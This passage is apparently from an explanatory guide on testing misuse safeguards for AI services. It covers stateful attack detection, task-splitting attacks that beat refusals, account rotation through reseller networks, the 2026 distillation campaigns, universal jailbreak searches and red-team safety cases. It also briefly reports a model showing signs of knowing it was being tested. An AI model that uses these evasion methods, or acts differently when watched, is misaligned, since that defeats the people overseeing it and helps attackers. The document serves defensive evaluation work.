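Li, Zhang and their co-authors therefore moved from comparing single pairs of queries to analyzing whole query histories. Their program links each new query to the most similar earlier ones in a graph. An attack forms a tree in this graph because the attacker tries many variations of one picture, moves to a slightly different picture, and tries many variations of that. Ordinary pictures don't form such trees. A statistical check discards most harmless queries, and a neural network then examines the shape of the remaining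 graphs. This cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 4.08%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. The same idea could work for reworded text, but these figures apply to images, where the attack has to proceed in small steps.

### Catching more attacks raises more false alarms

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that a lower false-alarm rate also lowers the highest detection rate such a detector can reach. Their simplest model rounds the features of each image to whole numbers and treats two queries with the same result as an attack. With one feature, the proof gives

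$$\alpha_{\text{det}} \le 1-m\,(1-\alpha_{\text{fp}})$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{det}}$ is the detection rate, $\alpha_{\text{fp}}$ is the false-alarm rate, and $m$ is the chance that the attacker's random change shifts the feature by more than half a unit. If $m$ is 60%, a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate can catch at most 46% of the attacker's queries. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% lowers this limit to 40%. In this example, how widely the attacker spreads the queries matters more than the false-alarm rate. If $m$ rises to 90%, the limit at a 0.1% false-alarm rate is 10%.

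A more general version of the proof covers detectors that use a distance threshold. The ceiling then also depends on how much ordinary queries differ from each other and how evenly the encoding preserves distances. Hooda and colleagues tested the encodings from Blacklight and PIHA on two large image collections, and catching more attacks always meant accepting more false alarms. On one collection, PIHA's encoding caught more attacks than Blacklight's at the same false-alarm rate. A better encoding can therefore catch more attacks without adding false alarms, but changing the threshold alone can't improve both rates.

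The proof covers images with random noise, not sentences, but the pharmacy faces a similar trade-off. If it lowers the similarity needed for a match, it catches looser rewordings of the dosage question but also flags parents who ask ordinary questions about several medicines.

### When the questions have little in common

Similarity helps only if an attacker's queries resemble each other. An attacker can also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions on different subjects. OpenAI has described people who used its models for each step of fraudulent job applications. A request for a cover letter and a request for help with an interview question are both ordinary and dissimilar, so the fraud is visible only when they are considered together.

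In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to measure this problem. They needed questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models can't answer. An attacker gains nothing from a stronger model if a weak, unguarded one can already answer the question. They generated candidates by having GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing benchmark on hazardous knowledge to be harder and more harmful.

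| Filter | Questions left |
|---|---|
| None | 4,800 |
| Several strong models agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| A safety-trained Claude model refuses the question | 1,227 |
| Weak models get it wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 biology questions |

An appendix instead describes three rounds and 7,500 candidate questions. In that account, 57 passed the filters, and the researchers removed seven that were too similar to others. Both accounts end with 50 questions. The researchers also made 15 cybersecurity questions. They treated agreement among the strong models as a sign that an answer was correct, so a mistake shared by those models could remain in the set.

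Splitting the task worked well against the models with the strictest refusals. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, 18.7% with the best conventional jailbreak, and 50.6% when the questions were split. Guessing gets about a quarter of such multiple-choice questions right. The gain depends on which model the attacker already has. Qwen3-235B, a strong open model, scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help.

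Brown and colleagues then tested whether a detector could tell these split questions from similar ones that served no forbidden purpose. They reported the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | Judging one prompt | Judging the user's history |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | 0.60 | – |
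| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on examples of the attack | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Conventional jailbreaks were easier to spot. On single jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.71 as released and 0.89 after training.

A detector given only a user's latest messages can miss suspicious ones if a long run of harmless messages follows them. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from histories of 10 to 400 prompts, and asked a model whether those prompts, read together, pointed to misuse. The larger model benefited much more from the history than the small one, probably because the task requires inferring a purpose from several clues.

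The alert figures are less encouraging. The table shows how many alerts were correct when the researchers set each detector to catch 90% of harmful cases.

| Harmful share of an attacker's prompts | Correct alerts, judging single prompts | Correct alerts, judging users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
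| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

Between 81% and 87% of the alerts about users were wrong. The paper lists these percentages as false positive rates, but each equals 100% minus the share of correct alerts, so they don't show what share of harmless users the detector flagged.

The bottom row of these results casts doubt on Brown and colleagues' conclusion that the user-level detector still works when harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in 4,000 is harmful, more than 90% of histories with 400 prompts contain no harmful prompt. No detector could catch 90% of such users without also flagging most harmless ones. Unless the researchers used much longer histories for this table, the 17.4% may mostly reflect the share of harmful users in the sample. The AUC results are better evidence that user history helps detection.

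Results on a real service could also differ. The harmless users in this test asked about hazardous biology, while the pharmacy's customers mostly ask about parcels and refunds, which a detector can easily tell from an attack. But the researchers trained Llama Guard on examples of the same attack they tested, and a real attacker may use another method.

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute similarly concluded that defenders should monitor whole batches of queries in addition to checking single interactions.

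### Linking accounts

Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace all of a person's queries to one account. They acknowledge that an attacker could rotate between accounts, but point out that each new account may require another payment method or identity check, and that the switching itself may look unusual. With account linking, a provider tries to reconstruct a person's full query history by inferring that several accounts have the same operator.

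| Shared feature | What it may mean | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | One person pays for all the accounts | A family or a care home |
| Network address | The requests come from one place | A hospital or university |
| Start and stop times | One program schedules the requests | A school class or office hours |
| Prompt structure | One script writes the messages | A popular template or app |
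| Narrow subject | The accounts collect answers for one purpose | A course assignment |

A linking program gives each feature that accounts share a weight. For example, a card used by three accounts is stronger evidence of a common operator than a university address used by ten thousand. The program connects two accounts if they have enough in common and treats each connected group as one operator. The pharmacy can then apply its flag budget and similarity search to the group's combined history.

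Adding up the weights can overstate the evidence, because some features are correlated. A family in one house may share a payment card, an address and shopping hours. These three matches have one cause, so they should count for less than three unrelated ones.

Coincidences are also common when a program compares every account with every other. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs. Even if only one unrelated pair in a billion matched by chance, the program would create 50,000 false links. Each false link joins everyone connected to one account with everyone connected to the other, so a harmless family could inherit an attacker's flags. The pharmacy should use a link to start a review, and suspend a group only if unrelated features support the connection.

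### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The largest public cases of account linking involve harvesting a model's outputs to train another model. Companies often use this kind of training, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

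| Laboratory | Exchanges | Abilities they sought | Grounds for naming the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive queries | Request metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
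| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic says it connected DeepSeek's accounts through synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods. Moonshot was harder to detect because it used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached the model by several routes. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. A sudden shift shared by several accounts is evidence that they belong together.

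According to Anthropic, the signs of distillation are huge volume in a few areas, repetitive structure, and a focus on abilities that are valuable for training. In its example, a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless on its own but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Across all the accounts, the totals work out to an average of fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a per-account volume limit could have missed many of them.

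The laboratories reached Claude through resellers, since Anthropic doesn't offer it commercially in China. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Hooda and colleagues cite a detector that forced attackers to open as many as 65 accounts to copy a single model, which would hardly slow a network of that size. The network also mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Linking accounts can therefore identify a reseller's accounts without showing who sent a particular request, and banning them all would affect customers who had nothing to do with distillation.

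Anthropic says it has built detectors for coordinated accounts and for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. It shares technical signs of such campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also verifies educational, security research and startup accounts more strictly, because attackers abused these types of account most often.

These are one company's claims. Anthropic says it is highly confident in the attributions and that industry partners confirmed some of them, but its post does not include the underlying records or a false-alarm rate. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly to the allegations or to requests for comment when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

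Other providers have reported similar activity. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek the year before. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). Google made comparable claims that month, according to Lawfare. These reports make it more likely that such campaigns exist, but they don't independently confirm the number of accounts or exchanges in Anthropic's case.

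Anthropic later described larger campaigns. In a letter to US lawmakers, it said operators affiliated with Alibaba had used roughly 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), lists distillation as one of seven areas of misuse. According to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, Anthropic says it disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The two Alibaba totals can't be added because their periods overlap.

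The Alibaba figures imply very different rates of use per account. In the letter, each account averages about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy person could produce. At the later campaign's peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each. That is one every 100 seconds around the clock. A detector for heavy use would flag those accounts individually, but finding the slower ones requires linking accounts.

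The NSA, CISA and FBI joined the accusations in September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies advise providers to look for heavy use relative to the subscription price, new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) also lists use without idle periods, coordinated groups of accounts and sudden changes in identifying metadata. Because the companies spread requests over several providers, cloud platforms and resellers, the agencies recommend that these businesses compare what they see.

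The advisory contains at least one error. It places DeepSeek's data collection for the R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the sources. The advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. In late October, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much China's AI industry as a whole relies on distillation.

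### Why most alerts are false

When few accounts are probing, most alerts are false, just as most of a judge's flags are when harm is rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 100 belong to probers. The detector catches 90% of probing accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It raises 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. With a share $\pi$ of probing accounts, the share of correct alerts is

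$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{det}}\,\pi}{\alpha_{\text{det}}\,\pi+\alpha_{\text{fp}}\,(1-\pi)}$$

If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert, reviewing them all takes about 840 hours. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine accounts in a million for half the alerts to be correct.

Improving the detection rate hardly helps. A perfect detector with the same false-alarm rate would find ten more probers, but still only 1% of its alerts would be correct. A second check can help much more. If it uses different evidence, keeps 90% of the true alerts and removes 99% of the false ones, it leaves 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones, which people can review. As with a second judge, this works less well if both checks make the same mistakes. For example, a similarity detector and a volume detector may both flag a care home that asks about medicines all day.

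The pharmacy should also state its false-alarm rate per account and period. Chen and colleagues chose a rate of 0.1% per query. At that rate, if errors are independent, a customer who sends ten messages a day has a 1% daily chance of a false alert, while the care home, which sends 600, has a 45% chance. The period matters because an account-level rate of 0.1% produces many more false alerts if it applies to each day rather than each year.

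The response to an alert should reflect how often alerts are wrong. If fewer than one in a hundred is correct, an alert can justify a closer automatic check, but not a ban. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering answers when a provider suspects distillation. Help Net Security reports that providers may also move suspected operators to weaker models without telling them. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to adapt, but a researcher flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why, and so would have no reason to appeal. In a drug information service, altered answers could be dangerous.

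### Testing a detector

Published tests of detectors for language models are scarce. Brown and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping conversations to find coordinated abuse, came without a published quantitative evaluation. System owners therefore have to measure a detector's performance on their own traffic.

| Test | What to vary | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Replay harmless traffic | Type of customer, season | False alerts per 1,000 accounts and month |
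| Plant a campaign in one account | Speed, wording, share of harmless messages | Queries sent before the system acts |
| Plant a campaign across accounts | Number of accounts, features they share | Share of accounts linked, total queries sent |
| Replay bulk and research use | Volume, regularity, topic | False alerts, time until a person clears them |
| Let an informed red team attack | How much it knows about the detector | Loss of detection compared with the other tests |

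For harmless traffic, the pharmacy replays recorded messages in their original order and with their original timing, but replaces account names with codes. Shuffling the messages would destroy the patterns that cause false alarms, such as a parent asking six questions in one night about a child's fever. By the rule of three, the pharmacy would need about 330,000 independent accounts without a false alert to support the false-alert rate of nine in a million from the earlier example. Recorded traffic may also contain attackers, so someone should review the alerts before counting them as false.

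To test a detector, the tester plants probing campaigns in the replayed traffic. As in the rate-limit tests, the tester uses a harmless stand-in for the forbidden subject, such as how much fertiliser to give a tomato plant. In some campaigns the tester rewords a single question, and in others the tester asks different questions that together serve an agreed harmless goal. The tester runs each campaign at several speeds and with different numbers of accounts, because a detector that catches one account sending a thousand messages a day may miss a hundred accounts sending ten each. Twenty campaigns of one kind are only a start, since a detector that catches all of them could still miss up to 14% of such campaigns.

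A detector can catch every account and still act too late if it allows too many queries first. Suppose each attempt at a forbidden question has a one in a thousand chance of success.

| Campaign | Attempts before the system stops it | Chance of at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| One account, suspended after 40 attempts | 40 | 3.9% |
| 100 unlinked accounts, each suspended after 40 | 4,000 | 98.2% |
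| 100 linked accounts, suspended together after 200 in total | 200 | 18.1% |

All three campaigns count as detected, so the tester should report the distribution of attempts before suspension, including the slowest cases, as well as the share of campaigns caught. The tester has to count attempts until the system acts, because it keeps answering while an alert waits for review. If the pharmacy runs its detector once a night, an attacker can use the whole day's message allowance before it runs. For harvesting, the useful measure is the number of answers collected.

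Harmless use can look like probing when safety researchers send many variations of forbidden questions, companies run nightly test suites, or a class of pharmacy students asks about the same medicine in the same hour. A detector's overall false-alarm rate can hide a high rate in one of these small groups. Suppose 200 of a million harmless accounts belong to safety researchers, and the detector flags half of them. Those 100 false alerts add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate. The tester should therefore report the false-alarm rate for each group separately. Registering known test accounts in advance prevents some false alerts, but an attacker may try to register too.

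People who know how a detector works should also test it. Hooda and colleagues report that the Blacklight detector had cut the success rate of some attacks to as little as 0%, but an adaptive attack tested by Li, Zhang and their co-authors succeeded against it more than three-quarters of the time. The red team should learn the detector's general design and see the same rejections and bans as a customer. If its campaigns last much longer than the tester's own, the earlier results were too optimistic.

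### Privacy and how long to keep data

Stateful detection requires keeping records of what people asked. For the pharmacy, these include questions about pregnancy, depression and sick children. Chen and colleagues warn that storing queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks, and they keep compact encodings instead of full images. Text embeddings also save space, but they don't make the records anonymous. An embedding has to preserve a message's meaning for the comparison to work, so someone who obtains it may learn what the message was about.

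How long messages are kept determines which slow campaigns the detector can catch. With the pharmacy's limit of ten near neighbours in 30 days, an account can send ten related questions a month without an alert. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, that gives the person a 1% chance of a harmful answer each month. Keeping messages for 90 days with the same limit would reduce this to about 0.3%. This small improvement may not justify storing every customer's health questions for three times as long if the harmful answer is a wrong dose of fever syrup, but it might if the answer helps someone make a biological weapon.

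Longer records also do little against someone with many accounts. A hundred unlinked accounts at the 30-day limit have a 63% chance of at least one success in a month, and still have a 28% chance with 90 days of records. Linking the accounts would help more, but it requires payment details, network addresses and times of use. Anthropic's description of tracing requests to individual researchers shows how much such metadata can reveal about a person.

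The pharmacy can limit the intrusion by storing less about most customers. It could delete ordinary messages after a few days and keep only the most suspicious ones for longer, as in the 30-prompt history that Brown and colleagues tested. It could also store the data for account linking separately from the messages, and show reviewers a name only after they confirm an alert. Deletion removes evidence, so the tester should repeat the planted campaigns with the shortened records before the pharmacy adopts the change.

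A mistaken alert does more harm when companies share it. If the pharmacy wrongly labels the care home as a prober and passes on the home's payment details, other services may block the home too. Each shared record therefore needs an expiry date, a note on how strong the evidence is, and a way to send corrections to every company that received it.

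## Testing the whole system and deciding whether it is good enough

The pharmacy's tester now has separate results for the model's refusals, the filter, the rate limits and the detector. To decide whether to open the assistant to customers, the pharmacy has to estimate what an attacker could get past all of them together.

### Why failure rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose the model answers 10% of forbidden questions and the filter misses 10% of them. If the two fail independently, 1% of the questions get through. But the correct calculation needs the filter's miss rate on the questions that the model answers:

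$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{model answers}) \times P(\text{filter misses} \mid \text{model answers})$$

If the filter misses half of those, 5% get through. Karne's tests of Gemma showed this kind of overlap.

Figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) suggest a similar overlap inside a single layer. A monitor checks both the user's prompts and the model's output. The table shows the monitor's recall, the share of high-risk cases it catches. The last column is calculated from the first two.

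| Subject | Prompts | Output | Overall | Overall, if the two checks failed independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

If "overall" means that at least one check caught the case, the monitor missed about four times as many cases as two independent checks would have. OpenAI chose difficult cases for this test, so the rates don't describe ordinary traffic. The company trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two fail on fewer of the same cases. A tester can measure the remaining overlap by running the filter on the harmful answers the model actually gave.

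Attackers also change their methods after a block. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. The best one let GPT-5.6 Sol solve 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with blocking switched off, 10% with blocking on, and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. That last result applies only to that one jailbreak. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours.

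OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on a single task, because serious misuse in cybersecurity takes dozens to hundreds of steps. It argues that if each step needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the number of steps. This is true if every failure forces the attacker to start again. With 20 steps and a 50% chance of success at each, a complete run works about once in a million tries. But an attacker who can repeat a failed step needs only 40 attempts at steps on average, 20 of which fail. The main obstacle is then the ban those failures may trigger, so a test of the whole system has to include bans.

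### Exempt and ordinary test accounts

Including account limits and bans in the test is difficult because the system closes an ordinary account after a few flagged messages, long before a tester has enough answers to measure a rare failure. If the provider exempts the account from them, the tester can collect enough answers, but the results cover only the filters and the model's refusals.

An exempt account may not even measure refusals correctly. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI makes Astra even stricter with higher-risk accounts, so an exempt account that keeps its normal rating doesn't show how often Astra may refuse a real attacker after a few flags. The provider can solve this by giving the tester two exempt accounts, one with a normal rating and one with a higher-risk rating.

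*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing in two stages. In the main evaluation, when the system would have banned a red teamer's account, it instead notifies them and adds a time penalty to their score, so they still have a reason to avoid bans. In a separate ban evaluation, other red teamers try to get new accounts past the identity checks, and the time they need determines the penalty. Experts estimate the cost of illegal methods that the red team can't use. The ban evaluation only has to be repeated when the identity checks change.

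Suppose a red teamer gets a forbidden answer after six hours and three simulated bans. If replacing a banned account takes four hours, the attack would have taken 18 hours on the real system.

This penalty assumes attackers replace accounts one at a time, but a reseller network like the one Anthropic described has replacements ready and loses almost no time. The penalty also leaves out fear of prosecution, which might deter some people completely. The tester can check the combined estimate with a small third run on ordinary accounts, with every limit and ban switched on.

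### A worked example with bans and replacement accounts

Suppose the pharmacy's filter flags half of an attacker's failed attempts, and the pharmacy closes an account at its fifth flag. The attacker then gets about ten failed attempts per account ($5/0.5=10$). On the earlier Beta curve ($\alpha=0.4$, $\beta=4$), an attacker who wants the answer to one request, picked at random from the test set, has a 40.7% chance of getting it within ten attempts. Using ten accounts in turn gives the attacker about 100 attempts and raises the chance to 73.6%.

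These figures treat the number of attempts as fixed, although one account may last for five attempts and another for twenty. The exact calculation averages the earlier flag-budget formula over the Beta curve and gives 39.9% and 73.5%. The same calculation shows what each improvement to the system would achieve:

| Change to the system | Success with one account | Success with all the accounts the attacker can open |
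|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 74% (ten accounts) |
| The filter flags 90% of failed attempts | 31% | 67% (ten accounts) |
| The filter blocks and flags half of the harmful answers it used to miss | 26% | 65% (ten accounts) |
| The pharmacy closes accounts at the third flag | 31% | 68% (ten accounts) |
| Identity checks limit the attacker to two accounts | 40% | 52% (two accounts) |

Better filters and faster bans help most against a person with one account. Stronger identity checks don't affect the first account, but they help most against someone who keeps returning with new accounts.

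Faster bans also hurt harmless customers. The filter wrongly flags about three messages a day from the care home in the earlier example. If flags never expired, the care home would typically reach its fifth flag on the second day. If accounts were closed at the third flag, it would often lose its account on the first day. The pharmacy therefore needs flags that expire or a higher flag limit for verified customers, but both give an attacker more attempts.

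Like the earlier forecasts, the calculation assumes that attempts at a request are independent. The true risk is higher if the attacker learns from refusals or reuses a successful wording, and lower if the pharmacy links the ten accounts and closes them together or if early flags make the system stricter. The curve comes from a simulation, so the pharmacy would have to fit its own before using the percentages in a decision.

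### Five steps towards a decision

The pharmacy still has to decide whether a 74% chance is acceptable. The AI Security Institute recommends five steps for evaluating safeguards, which the pharmacy could apply as follows:

| Step | The pharmacy's version |
|---|---|
| State the requirements | A customer without special skills must not get a child's dose from the assistant, even with ten accounts and a month of trying |
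| Plan the safeguards | List the identity checks, limits, filters and refusals, and who maintains each |
| Document the evidence | Collect the red team's results, the paraphrase tests and the planted campaigns |
| Plan regular reassessment | Repeat the tests every quarter, after each update and whenever a new jailbreak becomes public |
| Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient | Write down the argument for opening the assistant, and ask an outsider to criticise it |

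The requirement should name the attackers it covers and any assumptions about them. The team also has to set the requirement before it sees the results, because otherwise it can easily choose a standard that the system meets. AISI suggests that third parties either gather evidence themselves or assess the developer's evidence, and that developers publish the final justification, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

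### The misuse safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The argument has six steps:

1. The developer sets a threshold for the harm it will accept, such as an expected number of deaths a year. It also defines the attacker as a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.
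2. Experts write a set of forbidden requests that represents what such a person would need to ask.
3. Red teamers try to get useful answers to those requests, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The result is a curve for each red teamer that relates hours of work to requests fulfilled.
4. The developer adds the time cost of bans to the curves and extends them into a general trend.
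5. An "uplift model" converts that effort into an estimate of how much harm the assistant adds.
6. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimate is below the threshold, and keeps testing afterwards.

The red team has to be at least as capable as the attackers. The developer hires contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them bonuses for success, and makes sure they hold no shares in the company. The contractors may search the internet and buy jailbreaks, as an attacker could.

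Vulnerability patching needs an adjustment in step 3. The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours against the jailbreaks it has found. A red teamer with a universal jailbreak could fulfil every request before the next update, while a real attacker could use only a few answers a day. So during the test, the developer also updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests.

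The uplift model calculates the expected harm per year as

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts a year and $D$ is the damage a successful attempt causes. The function $f(t)$ describes how long people keep trying, and $p(t)$ is their chance of success after time $t$. The developer calculates $R$ with the protected assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

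Safeguards enter the model as lost time. If an attacker can make $Q$ useful requests a day and needs $E(r)$ extra days to get $r$ of them past the safeguards, then

$$p_{\text{protected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

For example, suppose ten people a year attempt some attack, and eight give up after 30 days and two after 90. The safeguards triple the time every request takes, so an attacker gets as much done in 90 days with the protected assistant as in 30 days with the unprotected one.

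| | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 90 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Unprotected assistant | 2% | 10% | 0.36 |
| Protected assistant | 0% | 2% | 0.04 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.34 expected successes a year and the protected one adds 0.02, or one every 50 years. Multiplying by the damage per success gives the number that the developer compares with its threshold. (The paper's formula for the risk with no assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake. As printed, it would give a negative uplift for almost any safeguard.)

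After release, red teamers keep searching, and the developer pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden universal jailbreak to see whether a month is enough. With their example settings, the risk took three months to reach the threshold because novices needed a long time to complete an attempt.

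### The weakest assumptions

The case works only for harm that takes many requests. It assumes that a novice must spend at least two weeks on an attempt, and Clymer and colleagues say it is difficult to justify where a few answers can do serious damage. The pharmacy's dosage answers are of that kind, because one wrong answer can be enough to cause harm, and having a month to respond would not help the parent who received it. The pharmacy would do better to limit the chance of a single harmful answer, as in the worked example.

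For slower harms, the three-month simulation assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. But a working jailbreak could attract more people once news of it spreads, and it also helps all current attempts at once. Helping many attempts at once doesn't by itself make the estimate of average harm wrong, provided that each person's chance of success is right, but it can concentrate several years' expected harm in one month.

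The model measures an attacker's effort in time. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program automates most of an attack, the hours a red teamer needs by hand are a poor measure of the effort required. A developer would have to add computing costs and the number of queries to the curves.

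Another premise is that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does after release. The paper supports this partly with the argument that language models don't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. This needs checking for each new model. In AISI's tests for sabotage of safety research, GPT-5.6 Sol showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 3.2% of samples in one set-up and 9% in another. Those tests didn't concern misuse, so they show only that the premise can't be taken for granted.

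The developer's own policy of reacting within a month is the evidence that it will do so. A record of past repairs, or a drill in which the developer must fix a planted weakness, would be stronger evidence. Clymer and colleagues recommend such drills in a footnote.

Most of the other inputs come from expert judgment, including the number of attempts and the chance of success without AI. The paper calls its uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Pessimistic estimates make the conclusion safer, but if every input is pessimistic, the developer may restrict a harmless product. A developer can at least vary each input and see whether the decision changes. In the example above, doubling the number of attempts raises the uplift from 0.02 to 0.04, while safeguards that fail completely raise it to 0.34, so the developer should spend most of its effort here checking the safeguards.

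AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the paper, describes the safety case as one of several options. A developer might instead show that its model is too weak to cause the harm, or rely on making society more resilient.

### How much expert effort an attack takes

AISI has published some measurements of the effort needed to defeat real safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, though the time they needed varied widely. The table combines one comparison from that report with two from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Xander Davies.

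| Comparison | Less time | More time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful subjects and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

AISI summarises the first row as a 40-fold increase. However, the ten-minute attack was already public and only had to be found and applied, while the seven-hour attack had to be invented. If someone published the new attack, the next person might also need only minutes. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". AISI adds that getting a model to answer may not indicate risk, because the answers could be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to use.

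A buyer can't infer from a provider's strong result for biological weapons that the same model protects dosage information, because some defences cover only one subject. AISI also found harmful requests that models answered without a jailbreak. More capable models weren't much harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the improvements mainly to the effort companies put into their defences.

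The July 2026 results for GPT-5.6 are newer, but they can't be read as a continuation of the earlier biology results, because they concern cybersecurity and AISI's testers had help an attacker wouldn't have, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the monitor's reasoning and instant feedback from the classifiers. An outsider would probably have needed longer. OpenAI has worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

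### Who may run the tests

The pharmacy rents the model, so it can't authorise every test alone. The tester should get written permission from the pharmacy, the provider, and any other company whose filter or servers the test will use. The permission should specify the accounts, dates, subjects and maximum number of queries, and name someone who can stop the test.

Large developers also invite outside testers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private organisations access from 3 June 2026, and they worked for more than a month. The testers used a connection that behaved like the product but also showed the monitor's reasoning. This kind of testing produces detailed results, but the company chooses who takes part.

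OpenAI also offers vetted users trusted access programmes for cybersecurity and biology, which allow more sensitive work with the model, such as analysing malware, but keep monitoring and the strictest blocks in place. Being allowed to analyse malware doesn't authorise a tester to attack the model's guardrails, so testers in these programmes should still ask for permission to do that.

Researchers who test without an invitation risk losing their accounts. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool", and its stated answer to mistaken flags is to expand trusted access for verified defenders. That helps people who qualify, but outsiders who want to check the company's claims still need its approval.

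A safe harbour would give such researchers more protection. The provider would publish rules for good-faith testing and promise not to sue people who follow them. It would also promise not to ban them, or to restore their accounts after a review. The promise about accounts is harder to keep, since any attacker can claim to be a researcher. Advance registration would help, particularly if an independent body decided who could register. The rules could also cap the number of queries and require testers to report working attacks privately and delete any harmful answers.

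Software companies have long handled private reports of security flaws. *From bugs to bypasses*, which AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in September 2025, examines how far that approach can work for AI safeguards. One difficulty is deciding when a researcher may publish, because a software company can often fix a specific flaw, but the GPT-5.6 tests suggest that fixing one jailbreak may leave similar ones working.

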